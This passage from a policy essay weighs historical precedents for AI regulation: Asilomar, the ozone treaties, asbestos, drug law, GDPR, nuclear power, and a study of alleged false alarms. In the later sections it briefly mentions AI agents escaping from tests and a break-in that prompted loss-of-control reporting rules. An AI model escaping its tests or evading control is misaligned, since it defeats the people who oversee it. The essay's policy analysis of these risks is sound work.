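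After more than ten years of experiments, Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. In a foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. That is a modest delay, but Walters served three terms on the committee that oversaw the guidelines and may not be impartial. Patients may also have waited longer for treatments. Some scientists had expected such delays. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned in 1973 that safety precautions would delay the effort to control cancer.

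Fredrickson also noticed that the rules restricted the very experiments that could have measured the danger. Gans later described this problem, in which people learn about a technology's harms only by using it. The NIH got around it partly by asking experts, who agreed at a 1977 workshop that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The NIH also paid for experiments to assess the risks.

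Walters thinks the main mistake was that the 1976 guidelines had no procedure for changing them, so any proposal to relax them could look like a violation. The 1978 version let anyone propose a change. The NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before a public meeting, the committee voted, and an official made the decision. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) traces the results. In July 1981 the NIH exempted research with the standard strain, which about 80% of studies used. Two scientists proposed going further and making the guidelines voluntary. One of them, David Baltimore, had helped write the call for a moratorium. The committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

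In the mid-1980s the committee began to review proposals to treat patients by altering their genes, a task its founders had not planned. This supports the argument that a government can reuse staff and procedures it built for a different danger. The reviews did not guarantee safety, though, and a participant in one gene therapy trial died in 1999.

Asilomar is good evidence that a precautionary rule need not be permanent. It is weaker evidence that frontier AI companies could regulate themselves in the same way, because they don't depend on government grants. Congress passed none of the 16 bills on recombinant DNA introduced in 1977, but the NIH funded most of the research and could withhold its grants.

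### Agreement first, limits later

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. By the early 1980s, scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in aerosol sprays, foams and refrigerators, were destroying it. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not commit to cutting any chemical. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, describes the convention as a framework for later efforts.

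In 1985, scientists announced the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed on the first controls on CFCs in the Montreal Protocol. They designed the treaty so that they could tighten it as evidence came in, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. In 1990, they replaced the original cuts with a complete phase-out by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries comply, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. In response to the treaty, industry had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

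Governments have since phased out more than 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025) reports projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Unusual weather made the 2026 ozone hole the largest in a decade, but a NASA scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) said it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of these chemicals had been as high as in 2000.

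The ozone treaties are probably the best precedent for starting with process rules and adding substantive ones later. Still, scientists reported the ozone hole so soon after the Vienna Convention that governments might have agreed on controls without it. Those governments also had advantages that AI regulators lack. Ozone depletion happened gradually, and scientists could measure it with trusted instruments. Nobody has a comparable instrument for the risk of losing control of AI. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a company gained little by moving its factory to one of them. An AI agreement would need a similar restriction, but a government cannot stop an open-weight model at a border as easily as a shipment of refrigerant.

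### A century of warnings

Asbestos, by contrast, was regulated late. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported in 1898 that the dust was harming workers. Britain introduced rules on dust in asbestos factories in 1931 but did not ban the last common type until 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling the fibres, typically appears decades after exposure, so people were still dying long after governments had acted. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts the toll in the hundreds of thousands.

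Late rules can also be clumsy. By the time asbestos was banned, builders had put it in millions of homes, as the Collingridge dilemma would predict. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group sceptical of precautionary regulation, complains in an article on the Cambridge Network site that householders must treat old ceiling coatings containing very little asbestos the same way as truly hazardous material. The complaint is reasonable, but asbestos would have been easier to remove if it had been less widespread.

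The early victims of asbestos inhaled the same fibres as the later ones, so their illnesses were direct evidence of what wider use would do. A biased hiring tool provides no such evidence about an engineered pathogen, so the asbestos case does not show that every present harm foreshadows a larger one. It better supports helping AI's present victims promptly, since nobody needed to predict a catastrophe to justify protecting workers in 1898.

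### Drug law after two disasters

In 1937 an American company dissolved the drug sulfanilamide in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing whether it was safe. The mixture killed more than 100 people. US law did not require safety tests, and a stronger bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1938 Congress responded to this specific failure with a law that made companies show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

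The next disaster led to a different kind of law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on expensive drugs that might not work when doctors discovered that thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. Almost all the victims were abroad, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved thalidomide for sale in the United States. Congress nevertheless passed Kefauver's amendments unanimously in 1962. Their main new requirement, proof that a drug worked, would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

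The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated that this requirement reduced the number of drugs with new active ingredients introduced each year by roughly 25. Companies had introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, when Peltzman estimated they would have introduced about 41 a year without the law. After subtracting the money that patients saved by not buying useless drugs, he found a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases.

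The FDA and others replied that researchers had used up the easiest discoveries. Peltzman's supporters pointed out that innovation had fallen much more sharply in the United States than elsewhere. This suggests that the law did reduce the number of new drugs, but not how many of the missing drugs would have helped patients, since the law was meant to keep ineffective ones off the market.

The law also had a benefit that was hard to measure in 1973. Greene and Podolsky (2012) credit it with laying the groundwork for the phased clinical trials that American medicine now uses to learn whether treatments work. A rule that requires evidence can therefore improve decisions for decades, as Casper and colleagues hope AI reporting rules will. But the drug law also kept drugs from patients while companies gathered the evidence, and an AI reporting rule would not normally delay a product. The law is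 therefore a closer precedent for requiring approval before release than for requiring reports.

### Apps and nuclear plants

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, required app developers to ask permission before using personal data for purposes such as targeted advertising. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the GDPR reduces both app use and consumer surplus (the value people get from apps beyond what they pay) by about a third in the long run.

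These are large losses, but the evidence for them is disputed. Google was removing low-quality apps from its store during the same period, and critics of the study argue that nobody can separate the effect of those removals from that of the regulation without more data from Google. The estimate also leaves out the value of privacy. The NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* notes that apps became less intrusive, which benefited people who care about privacy.

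Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't readily apply to laws on frontier AI. The GDPR applied to hobbyists with one app and large companies alike, while the state frontier laws reserve their heaviest duties for the largest developers. The study is more relevant to rules on everyday uses of AI, many of which would apply to small businesses. Rules for present harms may therefore cost more than rules for catastrophic ones.

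Safety rules for nuclear power may have increased other dangers. The policy scholar John Graham argued that precaution had effectively halted new US nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, leaving the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the decline began earlier. By late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine. Fuel prices had drained their finances, inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

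This is convincing evidence that the accident did not start the decline, but it does not settle how much safety rules added to construction costs. Regulators had already imposed requirements before 1979, and Hansen and Tickner also report that the cost of nuclear electricity quadrupled in the 1980s. The effects of rules and interest rates on costs are also hard to separate. If a regulator changes the required design when a plant is half built, the company must pay for the new parts and for more months of interest on its loans.

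That complicates the lesson of the DNA guidelines. Frequent revision imposed little burden when the NIH was relaxing its rules, but frequent tightening can be expensive for anyone who has already built something. AI developers can usually change a testing procedure faster than a utility can rebuild a reactor, so the problem should be smaller for them, though it could be serious for a rule on how companies construct their data centres.

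### The 88 alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of histories in which governments ignored signs of danger. The agency asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and what officials did about it, according to its *Twelve late lessons*. The editors also looked for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary but found none they considered suitable.

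In a review of *Late lessons from early warnings*, R. L. Maynard pointed out that if a regulator wrongly rejects a drug, nobody ever finds out that it would have been harmless. Readers also cannot tell from a collection of missed warnings how often regulators get things right. Successful precautions are hard to judge too. People feared that the Millennium Bug would disable computers in 2000, and edie reports that the European Environment Agency, which published the book, considered it as a possible false alarm. Companies had repaired their software beforehand, so the lack of serious failures could mean that the fear was exaggerated or that the repairs worked.

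In the agency's second volume, published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap. They collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms and checked each against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% to 95%) that the suspected risk did not exist.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
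|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Jury still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. False alarms make up only 4.5% of their full list of cases, which is striking because they took the cases from people who were looking for excessive regulation. But that share depends heavily on the unresolved cases. False alarms make up 12.5% of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner settled as either real risks or false alarms. If regulators had acted in all the unresolved cases and every one proved harmless, false alarms would make up 41% of the full list.

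Their standard also makes false alarms hard to find, because scientists can rarely be highly confident that something is harmless. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that their other criteria were too loose, sometimes treating, for example, a disputed statistical association as proof of a real risk, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a true value. Cox argues that such criteria could classify even nonexistent risks as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that others might sort some cases differently, but remain confident that true false alarms are few. A rule against a real risk can also cost more than it is worth, which their classification does not test.

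The four false alarms are in some ways more informative than the count. In one of them, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at a US army base in 1976, killing one. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme over reports of a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. No pandemic occurred, and the programme and resulting lawsuits cost more than $200 million.

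One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The head of the government's disease control centre rejected this because distributing the vaccine would take too long. The same approach did well in the worked example, where a legislature builds rules early but waits to bring them into force. But preparing early helps only if officials can act on the warning in time, and with AI they might have even less time than with influenza.

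Hansen and Tickner also suggest that governments can quickly correct excessive regulation, though their own evidence is mixed. Officials knew within a year that swine flu had not returned. But after the FDA withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, it approved no more irradiated foods until the 1980s, although the World Health Organization and others had endorsed the technology before then. A false alarm seems to last longest when no event can disprove it, as is likely the case with many fears about AI.

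### Do disasters produce good law?

The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997) he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Such events drew attention to a problem, but policy change depended partly on whether an organised group had a solution ready. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers pressed for safer buildings. After hurricanes, no comparable group pressed for change, and Congress concentrated on relief for the victims.

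This fits the drug laws well. Both disasters helped pass bills legislators had been working on for years. The 1938 bill addressed the cause of the deaths, while the 1962 bill addressed a problem Kefauver had cared about before the thalidomide disaster. A disaster can therefore get a law passed without ensuring that the law fits the problem. The discovery of the ozone hole led to better results partly because governments already had a treaty and a scientific process in place.

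This is an argument for drafting AI rules before the next serious incident. California's plan to add loss-of-control incidents to its reporting rules resembles the 1938 law because it would close a gap that the Hugging Face break-in revealed. If public anger over the break-in had helped pass a bill on chatbots for children, that bill would have resembled the 1962 law. It might still be worth passing, but it would not address agents that escape from tests.

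Birkland's idea also helps explain the long delay in regulating asbestos. Workers died one at a time, years after inhaling the dust, so no single event alerted everyone to the danger. Some present AI harms, such as discrimination in hiring, are similar, and a government that waits for a focusing event before acting on them may wait a very long time.

### What the comparisons can show for AI

People can find a case to support almost any view of regulation, such as asbestos for acting early or swine flu for waiting. Results from larger samples are less clear-cut. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) cites a comparison of 100 risks in which neither the EU nor the United States was consistently more precautionary than the other. Its own review of 15 EU laws and court decisions found that legislators did not consistently follow official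 guidance on precaution, which calls for reviewing measures as new evidence arrives.

Individual cases are more useful for testing general claims than for showing how often early action succeeds. Asilomar disproves the claim that early safety rules always last, and the 1962 drug law disproves the claim that a disaster shows legislators what to fix. Measuring how often early action succeeds would require a list of all the rules governments considered, including those they rejected, and an estimate of what would have happened if they had decided differently.

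AI's rapid change further limits the comparison. The NIH could revise its guidelines every three months while laboratories kept using much the same bacterium. As scientists learned more about that bacterium, a containment rule that was too strict in 1976 became easier to relax. At the pace METR has estimated, AI would change noticeably between revisions on the same schedule, so regulators may learn much less about the next model from their experience with the current one.

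These histories also come from technologies whose failures left people able to respond. Governments banned asbestos after it had killed many people, and they strengthened drug law twice after disasters. A catastrophe that destroyed the institutions meant to learn from it would leave no comparable history, so the absence of such a catastrophe from these cases cannot show that one is unlikely.
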